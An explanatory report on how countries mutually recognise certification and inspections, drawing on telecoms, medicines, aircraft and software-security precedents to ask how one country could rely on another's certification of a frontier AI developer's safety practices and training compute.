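# Mutual recognition of national certification for AI safety practices and training compute

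## What are certification, accreditation and mutual recognition?

Mutual recognition is an arrangement under which countries accept each other's test results, inspections or certificates, so that a manufacturer can pass one set of checks and sell in several markets. Governments use it for radio equipment, medicines, aircraft and other goods, and it might also work for advanced AI. A government whose citizens use a foreign company's model may want to know what precautions the company takes and how much computation it used to train the model, but the government usually has no power to inspect the company itself. A certificate from the company's home country could supply that information, if the government has grounds to trust it. Trade officials and engineers have spent decades working out what such grounds might be, so it helps to learn their terms first.

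Conformity assessment is the broadest term and covers any procedure that shows whether something meets a requirement. BSI, the British standards body, counts testing, inspection, certification and accreditation among its forms, and notes that a first, second or third party may carry it out. In ordinary usage, the first party is the maker, the second is the buyer, and the third is a body independent of both. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, so a manufacturer's own declaration is not certification.

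Accreditation is one level above certification. It is a formal finding that a testing laboratory, auditor or certification body is competent to do its work, and it does not vouch for the products they assess. The definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces, also includes impartiality and consistent operation.

### One router, from rule to foreign market

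Suppose a Canadian company makes a Wi-Fi router and wants to sell it in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment there, limits the interference that a device may cause, and US law forbids anyone to import or sell equipment that exceeds the limits.

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), a draft order, describes most of the remaining links. A test laboratory measures the router's emissions and writes a report. A certification body reviews the report with the rest of the application, decides whether the router complies, and sends the FCC the data it relied on. An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent. A government authority must also put the certification body forward, a step called designation. In the United States, the National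 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designates American certification bodies to the FCC and handles the designation of American bodies under the European Union's radio equipment rules. Finally, the importing country's regulator admits the router based on documents that others produced.

Applied Test Lab, a Calgary firm, is one example of a laboratory recognised abroad. ISED, Canada's industry department, lists it in *Canadian testing laboratories recognized by Foreign Mutual Recognition Arrangement/Agreement partners* as accredited by A2LA, an American accreditation body, to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The list also shows that Australia recognises the laboratory for four Australian standards and that the United States recognises it for parts of the American radio rules. The accreditation and the American recognition were both due to expire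 on 25 August 2025 unless renewed.

Nobody in the chain repeats the work done before them. The regulator does not measure the router, and the accreditation body never sees it, so a router can go on sale despite an error at the laboratory. The FCC has some protection against this. Once products are on the market, certification bodies must keep testing samples of the types they have certified. The FCC can withdraw recognition from a certification body that loses its accreditation or designation, or for other just cause, and all its recognition agreements preserve the American right to contest a foreign body's competence.

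The FCC notes that accreditation bodies do not consider national security or other questions of trustworthiness. A laboratory may measure accurately but be in a country whose government the importing regulator distrusts, and accreditation cannot resolve that concern. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies in countries that have no recognition agreement or comparable trade agreement with the United States. Its reasons included reciprocity, oversight and national security.

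### Three depths of recognition

Recognition varies in strength. Stronger recognition saves the exporter more work, but it also means the importing country relies more on someone else's judgement.

In the shallowest form of mutual recognition, the importing country keeps its own rule and lets a foreign body check that products meet it, as with the router. American agreements have two phases. In what the FCC calls phase one, a country accepts only the foreign laboratory's test data, and in phase two it also accepts, within limits, the foreign body's approval of the equipment. In both phases the router must satisfy American limits. The FCC takes part in eight such agreements. According to its draft order, it recognises 39 certification bodies, of which 16 are outside the United States, in seven partner countries. Under an FCC rule, a foreign body may approve equipment to American requirements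 only if its own economy lets American bodies do the same in return.

Recognition goes deeper when a country accepts a foreign *rule* in place of its own. This is called equivalence, a finding that another country's different rules achieve the same protection. Suppose country B requires bicycle helmets to have a certain thickness of foam, while country A limits the force that may reach the head in a drop test. A thin helmet from A could fail B's rule and still protect its wearer just as well. If B finds A's rule equivalent, it can admit helmets that meet A's rule, whatever their foam thickness. This takes more confidence than accepting a test, because B has to judge both the content of A's rule and whether A enforces it. A finding that covers a country's whole regulatory system, rather than a firm or a product, is called jurisdictional certification.

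A country can go further and accept any product lawfully sold in the other country. The European Union's internal market largely works this way for goods that EU-wide rules do not cover, or cover only in part. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, an EU country may not prohibit the sale of goods lawfully marketed in another EU country unless it has legitimate public interest grounds and the restriction is justified and proportionate. FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry, traces this principle to the *Cassis de Dijon* ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which concerned a French blackcurrant liqueur that was too weak to meet a German minimum for alcohol.

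At this depth, an authority that wants to keep goods out must justify the refusal. Germany does not first have to find that the French rule on liqueur is as good as its own. Under Regulation 2019/515, the authority's reasons must include the national rule it relies on, the public interest at stake, the scientific and technical evidence it considered, and evidence that the refusal is proportionate. Sales normally continue while the authority decides.

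Countries outside the EU cannot claim any of this. The European Commission warns against confusing the principle with the EU's recognition agreements with non-EU countries, and it has confirmed that the principle does not apply to goods imported directly from outside the Union. Even inside the Union, which has a common court, a common body of law and a Commission that reviews refusals, practice has lagged behind the principle, so states with no shared court should probably expect to do worse. Eubelius' *New Regulation on the marketing of products in the EU*, a law firm's note, reports the Commission's finding that national authorities often denied access to products whose sellers invoked the principle, and that many companies adjusted their products to each country's rules instead.

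### What the WTO agreement requires

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already have treaty duties on the two shallower depths of recognition under its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the agreement aims to stop technical rules and checks from becoming unnecessary obstacles to trade, while leaving members enough discretion to protect health, national security, the environment and consumers. These two aims are in tension in the agreement's articles on recognition.

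Under Article 6.1, members "shall ensure, whenever possible" that their central government bodies accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures, such as test results and certificates, even when those procedures differ from their own. This duty applies "provided they are satisfied" that the foreign procedures give an equivalent assurance of conformity. Governments may first need to consult, and the article names two subjects for consultation: whether the foreign bodies have "adequate and enduring technical competence", and whether to accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated. Members must take accreditation to international guides into account as an indication of competence. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, but does not require them to conclude one.

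Article 2.7, on foreign rules, is weaker. Members "shall give positive consideration to accepting as equivalent" other members' technical regulations, even if these differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules "adequately fulfil the objectives of their own regulations". On the face of the text, a member that considers foreign rules in good faith and then refuses to accept them has complied.

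Under both articles, the importing country initially decides for itself whether it is satisfied, though another member can take a dispute to the WTO's settlement procedure. Even after acceptance, Article 5.3 allows reasonable spot checks within a member's territory. Unlike the EU principle, the agreement does not require a member to admit goods merely because another member lawfully sells them. The agreement covers only products and their related production methods, not services, so it is an open question whether it applies to an AI model that customers reach over the internet.

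### Who vouches for the accreditation bodies?

Accreditation bodies vouch for laboratories and evaluate each other, rather than relying on a higher body that would itself need someone to vouch for it. As the OECD explains for laboratories, each signatory to the worldwide arrangement has passed a peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and then assesses and accredits laboratories under the relevant international standards.

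Until the end of 2025, two associations ran this system. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) dealt mainly with certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) with laboratories and inspection bodies. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced the change, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global ACI* confirms it. Global ACI merged the two associations' arrangements into one, and existing accreditations carry over. IAF and ILAC remain only as legal entities to protect their marks, which accredited bodies may keep using during a transition that should end around January 2029.

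The accreditation network is large and has experience with more than testing physical objects. At the end of 2024, IAF (2025) counted 86 accreditation bodies representing 100 economies, with 14,167 accreditations between them, and ILAC's *Facts & Figures* reports more than 114,600 laboratories accredited that year. European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition* reports that the merged organisation had 126 full members in January 2026 and covered eleven fields of accreditation. Two of those fields are more relevant to AI than laboratory testing is. Management system certification, with 7,513 accreditations in IAF's count, concerns how an organisation runs itself. Validation and verification bodies, with 703, check claims made by others.

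The mutual recognition arrangement binds accreditation bodies to trust each other's work, but governments are not parties to it, so European Accreditation's summary of the benefit, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!", is an overstatement. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers regulators a model clause that would require certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory, "for the relevant standard and scope". Until a regulator writes the clause into a rule, accreditation makes a foreign certificate more credible but gives it no legal force.

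### Country A, country B and two claims

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its safety practices are the evaluations, safeguards, security, incident reporting and release decisions it uses to find and limit serious risks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

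Now suppose that a frontier developer in country A trains a model, and that an accredited body in A certifies two claims:

1. The developer followed a stated set of safety practices.
2. The training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (A single chip doing 10^15 FLOP/s without a pause would need more than 600 years for this, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.)

The developer then offers the model to customers in country B. B's regulator has no right to enter the developer's buildings. The regulator could accept the work of A's auditors if they audit against B's rules, find A's rules on AI equivalent to B's, or admit any model that A allows on its market. If it relies on the certificate, it relies on those two claims about how the developer made the model.

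That kind of claim is awkward for another country to rely on. With a router, by contrast, the evidence is in the product itself. Under the FCC's *Requirements for Telecommunication Certification Bodies* (2018), which cover equipment for the telephone network, certification normally rests on tests of no more than one unmodified sample of each product type. One sample can be enough because the units are alike and the property being certified belongs to the unit. A regulator that doubts the certificate can buy another unit and test it in its own country without asking anyone's permission.

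B can check part of this by testing the model. Its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, can put thousands of questions to the model and record the answers. But the answers can't establish whether the developer ran its evaluations before release, kept intruders away from the model, or reported an incident last spring. Two developers could produce models that behave alike even if only one of them spent months on evaluation. The compute claim is also hard to check, because the training run is over, the chips have moved on to other jobs, and the finished model contains no record of how much compute was used. Most of the evidence consists of logs, records and the memories of staff, and the developer controls nearly all of it. Verification means checking a claim with evidence that does not rest on the word of the party making it, and for these claims there is little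 such evidence by the time B asks.

This contrast is a matter of degree. A manufacturing process can leave marks on the product, and a model's size and abilities may give rough clues to how much computation was used to train it. Trade rules also cover production as well as finished goods. The WTO agreement's definition of a technical regulation includes production methods related to a product, and Article 5 anticipates assessment at the site of facilities. A factory inspector can watch the next batch being made, but a training run may happen only once, and if no independent observer was present, B cannot ask for it to be repeated. B needs the consent of A or the developer to see any evidence that A's auditors collected at the time.

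## How has mutual recognition worked for medicines, aircraft, electronics and software security?

Medicine regulators have long had the same problem that country B has with an AI developer. A regulator cannot tell from a tablet whether the factory cleaned its equipment between batches, so it must send inspectors, often abroad, or rely on someone else's. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to share this work, in a treaty that also covered five other kinds of product. The six parts had the same signatories and general terms, but some were working by the end of 2000 and others never worked, so comparing them is a good way to learn what recognition needs.

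### The 1998 agreement, annex by annex

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (NIST, 1998) consists of a framework and six annexes. For most products, each side agreed to accept certificates from bodies that the other had designated to check products against the importing side's rules. The annex on medicine factories covered inspection reports rather than product certificates, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in the Federal Register (1998). Every annex began with a transition period in which the regulators were supposed to gain confidence in each other. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) traced what became of each annex in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*.

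| Annex | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct in 2003 |
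| Medicine factory inspections | 3 years | Never fully in operation; amended in 2017 |

By 2016 only the first two annexes were operating, and they covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had hoped to ease.

Conditions for mutual recognition were most favourable in telecommunications equipment. Manufacturers increasingly built to international standards, and their parts crossed several borders during production, so delays were expensive. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 certification bodies for the sector. But the EU had relaxed its own rule in 1998 to let manufacturers declare compliance themselves, and it did the same for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004. American exporters then no longer needed third-party certificates to sell these products in Europe. Part of the treaty's success was therefore in sectors where recognition had become less necessary.

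In electrical safety, the two sides disagreed over who should inspect the certifiers. The annex left on-site reviews of European bodies to European authorities, but the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, insisted on making its own visits. It began asking a fee for them in October 2000, and it rejected several applications because they were incomplete or not in English. The European Commission considered this a violation of the agreement. OSHA complained that the EU had passed on applications from 15 countries without significant review. The negotiators had agreed to rely on the European authorities' judgement, but OSHA, which would have to answer for an unsafe appliance, had never accepted it.

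The boat annex ended more quietly, after the EU revised its directive to add limits on noise and emissions. The annex covered only safety, so it no longer matched the rules. American boatbuilders had in any case preferred to keep using European certifiers they already knew.

FDA was responsible for the remaining two annexes, and neither lasted beyond its transition period. On medicines, the negotiators had not agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice, so they included both sides' definitions and promised to revisit them. FDA believed it had to review each member state's legislation and practice as well as the EU's directives, and it wanted European officials to join its inspectors for training and visits. It also complained that it had too little money. Yet Canada evaluated the same 15 European systems in a shorter transition period, as Correia de Brito and colleagues note, so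 the task was feasible for a regulator that wanted to complete it.

The European Commission concluded in a 2004 staff paper that mutual recognition agreements were no longer worth negotiating between countries that had not first aligned their rules. It also found that a political agreement could not guarantee results if an independent agency had to carry it out. That same year, the EU and the United States reached a separate agreement on marine equipment, covering about 49 types of product. This was relatively easy because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

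### Medicine factories, at the second attempt

The medicines annex later recovered, and its second version is the best-documented case of regulators relying on each other's inspections. A 2012 law let FDA recognise inspections by foreign regulators that could meet American requirements, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. FDA and the EU began studying each other's inspection methods in May 2014, according to FDA's web page *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. An amended annex followed in 2017.

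Under USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, the EU makes an "equivalence assessment" of the United States, and the United States makes a slightly different "capability assessment" of the EU. Both terms include later reassessment. The EU had only one agency to assess and found FDA equivalent in June 2017, while FDA had to assess each member state's authority separately. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the dates for a first group of countries (November 2017), Germany (June 2019) and Slovakia, the last (11 July 2019). According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the whole exercise took five years for 28 countries, including the United Kingdom.

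Veterinary medicines came later. The FDA recognised 16 national authorities for them in May 2023 and finished assessing the rest on 29 May 2026, 28 years after the original treaty. Human vaccines and products made from blood plasma were still outside the working scope in June 2026.

FDA limited its recognition of some authorities to certain products. It recognises Slovakia only for certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth, made in factories dedicated to a single product, and its recognition of Malta excludes sterile medicines, among others, according to a copy of its web page. FDA also tells companies that it accepts only inspections completed after a date it calculates for each partner, taking into account the partner's latest peer reassessment, its rules on conflicts of interest and whether it has corrected earlier faults. Both sides keep the right to inspect in the other's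 territory at any time, though EMA describes this as exceptional.

Mutual recognition has also reduced testing for companies. Since July 2019, when the FDA finished recognising every EU member state for human medicines, EU importers have not had to repeat quality tests on each batch made and tested in the United States, as long as the manufacturer sends a certificate with the batch.

The number of inspections the agreement has saved is harder to determine, because FDA might not otherwise have inspected some of the factories that foreign regulators visited. According to GAO, FDA made about 1,700 inspections in 2019, when its catalogue held about 4,200 factories. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* records that in the 2025 fiscal year it recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators, 368 of them in the EU and 24 in the United Kingdom. FDA itself made 199 routine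 inspections in the EU that year, including inspections of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover.

The FDA said that in 2019 it had cut routine inspections in the EU by 25 per cent because it could rely on its partners' reports, as quoted in the trade note *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*. According to Redica Systems, a company that sells inspection data, an FDA official said in October 2020 that the agency had received more than 200 European reports and deferred nearly as many inspections.

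Drug companies report a similar fall in inspections. The *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025* from EFPIA, the European industry association, credits the EU-US agreement with a positive effect. GMP Publishing's *EFPIA* reports that the survey's total for all inspections was about 25 per cent below the 2015–2019 level. Recognition may not fully explain the fall, because a shortage of inspectors would also reduce the number of inspections that companies report. GAO found that FDA made 36 per cent fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had lost investigators.

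The agreement helps FDA least in the countries where it has the most foreign factories to oversee. India and China have nearly 40 per cent of the foreign factories that make medicines for the American market. FDA began recognising European inspections in countries like these in March 2020, but its 2025 report lists none for either country. The EU was slower to rely on FDA's inspections outside the United States. Its national authorities have been allowed to do so case by case since October 2025, and they may then postpone their own inspections.

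Medicines are the closest precedent for AI, because FDA and its partners accept each other's judgements about how an organisation behaves. They came to accept these judgements by examining each other's inspectors as well as their reports.

### Software security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national body certifies the result, and the members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates within limits. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means the product was examined more deeply, but not necessarily that it is more secure. At EAL 2 the evaluators mostly test the product and study its basic design. By EAL 4 they also examine detailed design documents and source code.

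Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognised certificates up to evaluation assurance level (EAL) 4 under terms dating from 2000, but narrowed this in 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security office (BSI), recognition now covers levels up to EAL 2, evaluations of how a developer handles security flaws, and products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile". This is a shared list of security requirements, which an international group of specialists writes for one type of product. Certificates issued before the change remained valid.

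The reason was comparability. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* proposed more standardisation so that results would be "reasonable, comparable, reproducible". It also aimed to raise the general security of commercial products without severely affecting price or availability. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's skill and judgement, so two competent laboratories may examine the same source code and find different weaknesses. A country that accepts the certificate can't easily tell how thorough the laboratory was. Shared profiles reduce this problem by specifying what the laboratory must check, and supporting documents describe the tests.

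That precision takes continuing work. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists profiles whose supporting documents have passed a review for consistency with the standard separately from those still waiting. Common Criteria's *News and Events* shows that in late 2025 one group was asking for comments on changes to individual test steps for drive encryption. The same page announces that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, which accepts certificates without issuing any. Most countries have no frontier developer and few people able to evaluate one, so they might want the same status in an AI arrangement.

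Some European countries continued to recognise higher assurance levels among themselves under a separate agreement, SOG-IS. A small group with similar institutions could rely on more judgement than the worldwide group could. Countries that want an AI certificate with any depth would face the same choice between a small group and a worldwide one, because evaluators do not yet have settled tests for most of the dangers that concern governments.

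### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's decisions, even when hundreds of lives may depend on them. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed does most of the certification work, and foreign authorities then "validate" its decision, rechecking the parts they consider new or risky. The United States and the EU do this under an aviation safety agreement in force since 2011. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it.

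Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight control system called MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the importance of MCAS hard to recognise. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so a gap in what Boeing told the FAA also affected EASA.

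Foreign regulators stopped waiting for the FAA to act first. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and EASA a day later, while the FAA did not do so until 13 March. The FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020. EASA finished its own review, which included test flights, in January 2021 and set some different conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told members of the European Parliament that his agency would examine American designs more independently.

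The agreement survived. Validation had always let a foreign authority decide how closely to review the original certification, so EASA could trust the FAA less and still work with it. A crash had also provided public evidence that something was wrong, whereas a certificate of an AI developer's internal practices might be false for years without producing anything so visible.

### A deceived certifier and a political lapse

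The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a single certificate from the German certification body TÜV Rheinland, which had approved its quality system. Under EU rules, that approval counted in every member state. But PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the company's implants.

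TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and neither examined PIP's business records nor had the implants tested. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to do these things, although they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. EU rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

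PIP could deceive its auditor because it controlled what the auditor saw, and the purchase records that might have exposed it were in its own files. AI developers likewise hold their own logs. Recognition spread the damage because every other country had accepted the same certificate and had no routine reason to check again.

The EU's recognition of Swiss medical devices lapsed although nobody had found fault with Swiss checks. Switzerland follows EU rules and standards for industrial goods so closely that Correia de Brito and colleagues describe it as deeply integrated in the EU's market. A new EU regulation on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, and the recognition agreement needed an update to cover it. The EU had made the update depend on progress in talks about a wider treaty with Switzerland, and the Swiss government ended those talks the same day. Swiss manufacturers then had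 to appoint representatives inside the EU and relabel their products. If governments can withdraw recognition over an unrelated dispute, an AI developer can't assume that good audits will keep its certificate valid abroad.

### How much do these agreements increase trade?

Economists generally find that recognition agreements increase trade, but the evidence is thin. Vancauteren's 2009 survey for the OECD, as summarised by Correia de Brito and colleagues, found nine studies of such agreements based on interviews, questionnaires and case studies. Six reported a clear increase in trade, and three reported little or no effect. Two of three econometric studies found an increase. The third found none from the EU's agreement with Australia, though it used data from only two or three years after the agreement began.

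Using a database of regional trade agreements, Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) found that partners traded about 7 per cent more when their agreement contained commitments on technical barriers. The estimate covers all such commitments, including common standards, so it does not isolate the effect of mutual recognition. For conformity assessment, they found that trade increased more when partners recognised each other's results than when they adopted the same procedures.

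Baller (2007) studied how recognition agreements affected trade in telecommunications equipment and medical devices, separating companies' decision to start exporting from the amount they exported afterwards. The agreements encouraged new exporters. Existing exporters of medical devices also sold considerably more, but those of telecommunications equipment sold little or no more, possibly because established exporters already know a foreign laboratory and gain less from a new route to the market.

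All such studies must account for how countries choose their partners. Governments tend to sign agreements where trade is already growing and regulators already get along, so some of the measured increase in trade might have happened anyway.

Recognising tests can also save only a limited amount. Francois and colleagues (2013) estimated that regulatory barriers added about 21.5 per cent to the cost of American goods sold in the EU, and 25.4 per cent in the other direction. Correia de Brito and colleagues think that repeated testing accounts for only a few percentage points of this, and that most of the cost comes from designing products for two sets of rules. The estimates for telecommunications equipment support this view. Barriers there still added about 19 and 23 per cent despite a working recognition agreement, while in electrical and electronic goods, where the safety annex had failed,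 they added 6.5 per cent in both directions. These estimates leave out the cost of delay, which may be what exporters mind most.

### What successful arrangements have, and what AI lacks

Similar rules have mattered most to the success of mutual recognition in these cases. They made the marine equipment agreement easy, and the lack of them contributed to the failure of the medical device annex. Even close partners hesitate where the risks are high. Australia and New Zealand generally let goods lawfully sold in one country be sold in the other, yet in 2010 they made their exemptions for medicines, hazardous substances and road vehicles permanent. AI lacks similar rules, since governments disagree about what a developer must do and some require very little. But AI is a new field, and Correia de Brito and colleagues expect agreement to be easier in new fields, where regulators are not yet attached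 to their own methods. Governments might therefore do better to work on common requirements now than to wait until each has a mature system.

Successful partners also audit each other's inspectors, as the FDA and the European authorities did. These audits require a record of past inspections. Medicine regulators had decades of factory visits to examine, but AI has no comparable record. The accreditation network could supply the method of peer review, but reviewers would at first have very few AI inspections to examine.

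*The power to suspend recognition* is easier to provide, because negotiators could copy the clauses in the 1998 framework that allowed either side to suspend a certification body or its own duty to recognise results. Suspension would be less effective for AI than it is for aircraft. A regulator can ground a fleet, and it may be able to block an online service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

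To use that power in time, a regulator depends on *the exchange of incident reports*. The failed medical device annex provided for alerts between the two sides, and aviation authorities routinely share the findings of accident investigations. AI has some national reporting duties, but regulators have no settled practice of sharing the reports with foreign counterparts. Without that exchange, country B might learn of a failure from the news, long after country A's auditors had heard of it.

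AI most plainly lacks *slow-changing products*. A single change to EU rules made the boat annex obsolete. The FDA took five years to assess Europe's inspectors, and a frontier developer replaces its models many times in that period. A certificate for one model might lose its commercial value before a foreign government decided whether to trust it. The medicines agreement suggests a way to reduce this problem. The FDA's finding that an authority is capable also covers factories that open later. Recognition of a competent AI inspectorate could likewise outlast the models it inspects, provided that its methods keep up with new ones.

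## What could a national certificate of AI safety practices attest?

In the example of countries A and B, A's auditors certify that the developer "followed a stated set of safety practices", which can mean at least four things. The auditors might have examined how the company manages risk, tested one of its models, compared its conduct with its published promises, or compared its conduct with the law. A company can pass one of these checks and fail another, so even if B trusts A's auditors, it has to know what they examined before it can decide whether to rely on their certificate.

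### Four possible certificates

A *management system* is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work. If an auditor certifies one, B learns that the developer has put people in charge of risk, follows a procedure for assessing it, keeps records and corrects the faults it finds. The certificate does not show whether the procedure led to good decisions. The developer may have followed it and kept proper records, but still accepted on weak evidence the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon.

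A certificate of *test results* concerns the model itself. It could state that a particular version, with particular safeguards, scored below a stated threshold on a named set of tests. This is the nearest equivalent to the router's test report. But the result covers only dangers that someone has written a test for, and it may no longer hold if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough, since a model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools or more attempts. In a 2024 description of its evaluations, Britain's AI safety institute wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

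An auditor could instead certify *compliance with the developer's own framework*, the document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A pass means that the developer kept its promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model before release, but skips the test once. Another promises only to consider outside testing, considers it each time and always decides against it. The second developer passes and the first fails, although only the first had any models tested by outside experts.

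A certificate of *compliance with law* solves this problem only if the legislature sets requirements itself. Where the law mainly requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the certificate again shows little more than that the company kept its promises. The confidence any of these certificates deserves also depends on how closely the auditor looked, which a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would grade.

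### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify to it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, and any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, consider how their AI systems could affect people and society, and choose measures in response. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must state which it uses and explain why it leaves out the rest. It must also audit itself, review the results and correct any problems it finds.

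An outside certifier checks all this in two stages. It first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

The standard does not limit a model's capabilities. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier checks that the organisation applied them. A certifier could complete the audit without querying a model. The certificate may also cover only part of the organisation, so B would need to check whether its scope includes the teams that train new models.

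ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which requires certifiers to be impartial and bars them from selling consultancy on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the people who run an AI audit must together understand AI technology and its risks, and that the certifier must allow enough time for the work. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers are competent.

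This gives B better grounds to believe that qualified people did the audit, but it does not widen what they audited. The general standard forbids certified companies from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself was certified. The implant maker PIP, for example, had an approved quality system but sold defective implants.

Accreditation bodies around the world already accept each other's work on management systems, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably the easiest AI certificate to use abroad, though it provides the least information about any particular model.

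### The EU accepts foreign assessors, but not for frontier models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest provision for recognition in any major AI law. The provision applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Such a system must undergo a conformity assessment before it is sold. In many cases the provider does the assessment itself. In others, a *notified body*, designated by a member state to do assessments, examines the system or the provider's quality system and issues a certificate.

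Article 39 lets bodies from outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127*, a non-binding explanatory passage of the Act, connects this to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. It also calls on the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with non-EU countries. As in the router example, this is the shallowest form of recognition.

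Another part of the Act, on general-purpose AI models, covers frontier developers' practices. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission supervises these duties itself. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines, but it does not certify developers that comply. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. Developers can sign a code of practice and use it to show that they comply, and the code calls for outside evaluation in some circumstances. However, signing is a commitment by the developer that no third party certifies.

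Article 39 therefore does not apply to a frontier developer's safety practices. If A had an agreement with the EU, an assessment body in A could certify a recruitment tool built on the developer's model, but not the precautions the developer took when training the model.

### Illinois will require a signed audit report

The closest thing to a national certificate of safety practices is in a US state law, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm note *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out. Another firm's note, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts this with the laws of California, New York and the EU, which rely mostly on developers' own disclosures.

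The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage risks from using their models internally. Large frontier developers train models above a compute threshold and have annual revenues of more than $500 million. From 2028, they must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

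Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report has to describe:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the requirements, and any material deviations
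- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The lead auditor then signs the report to certify its results. A developer that makes a false statement about its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

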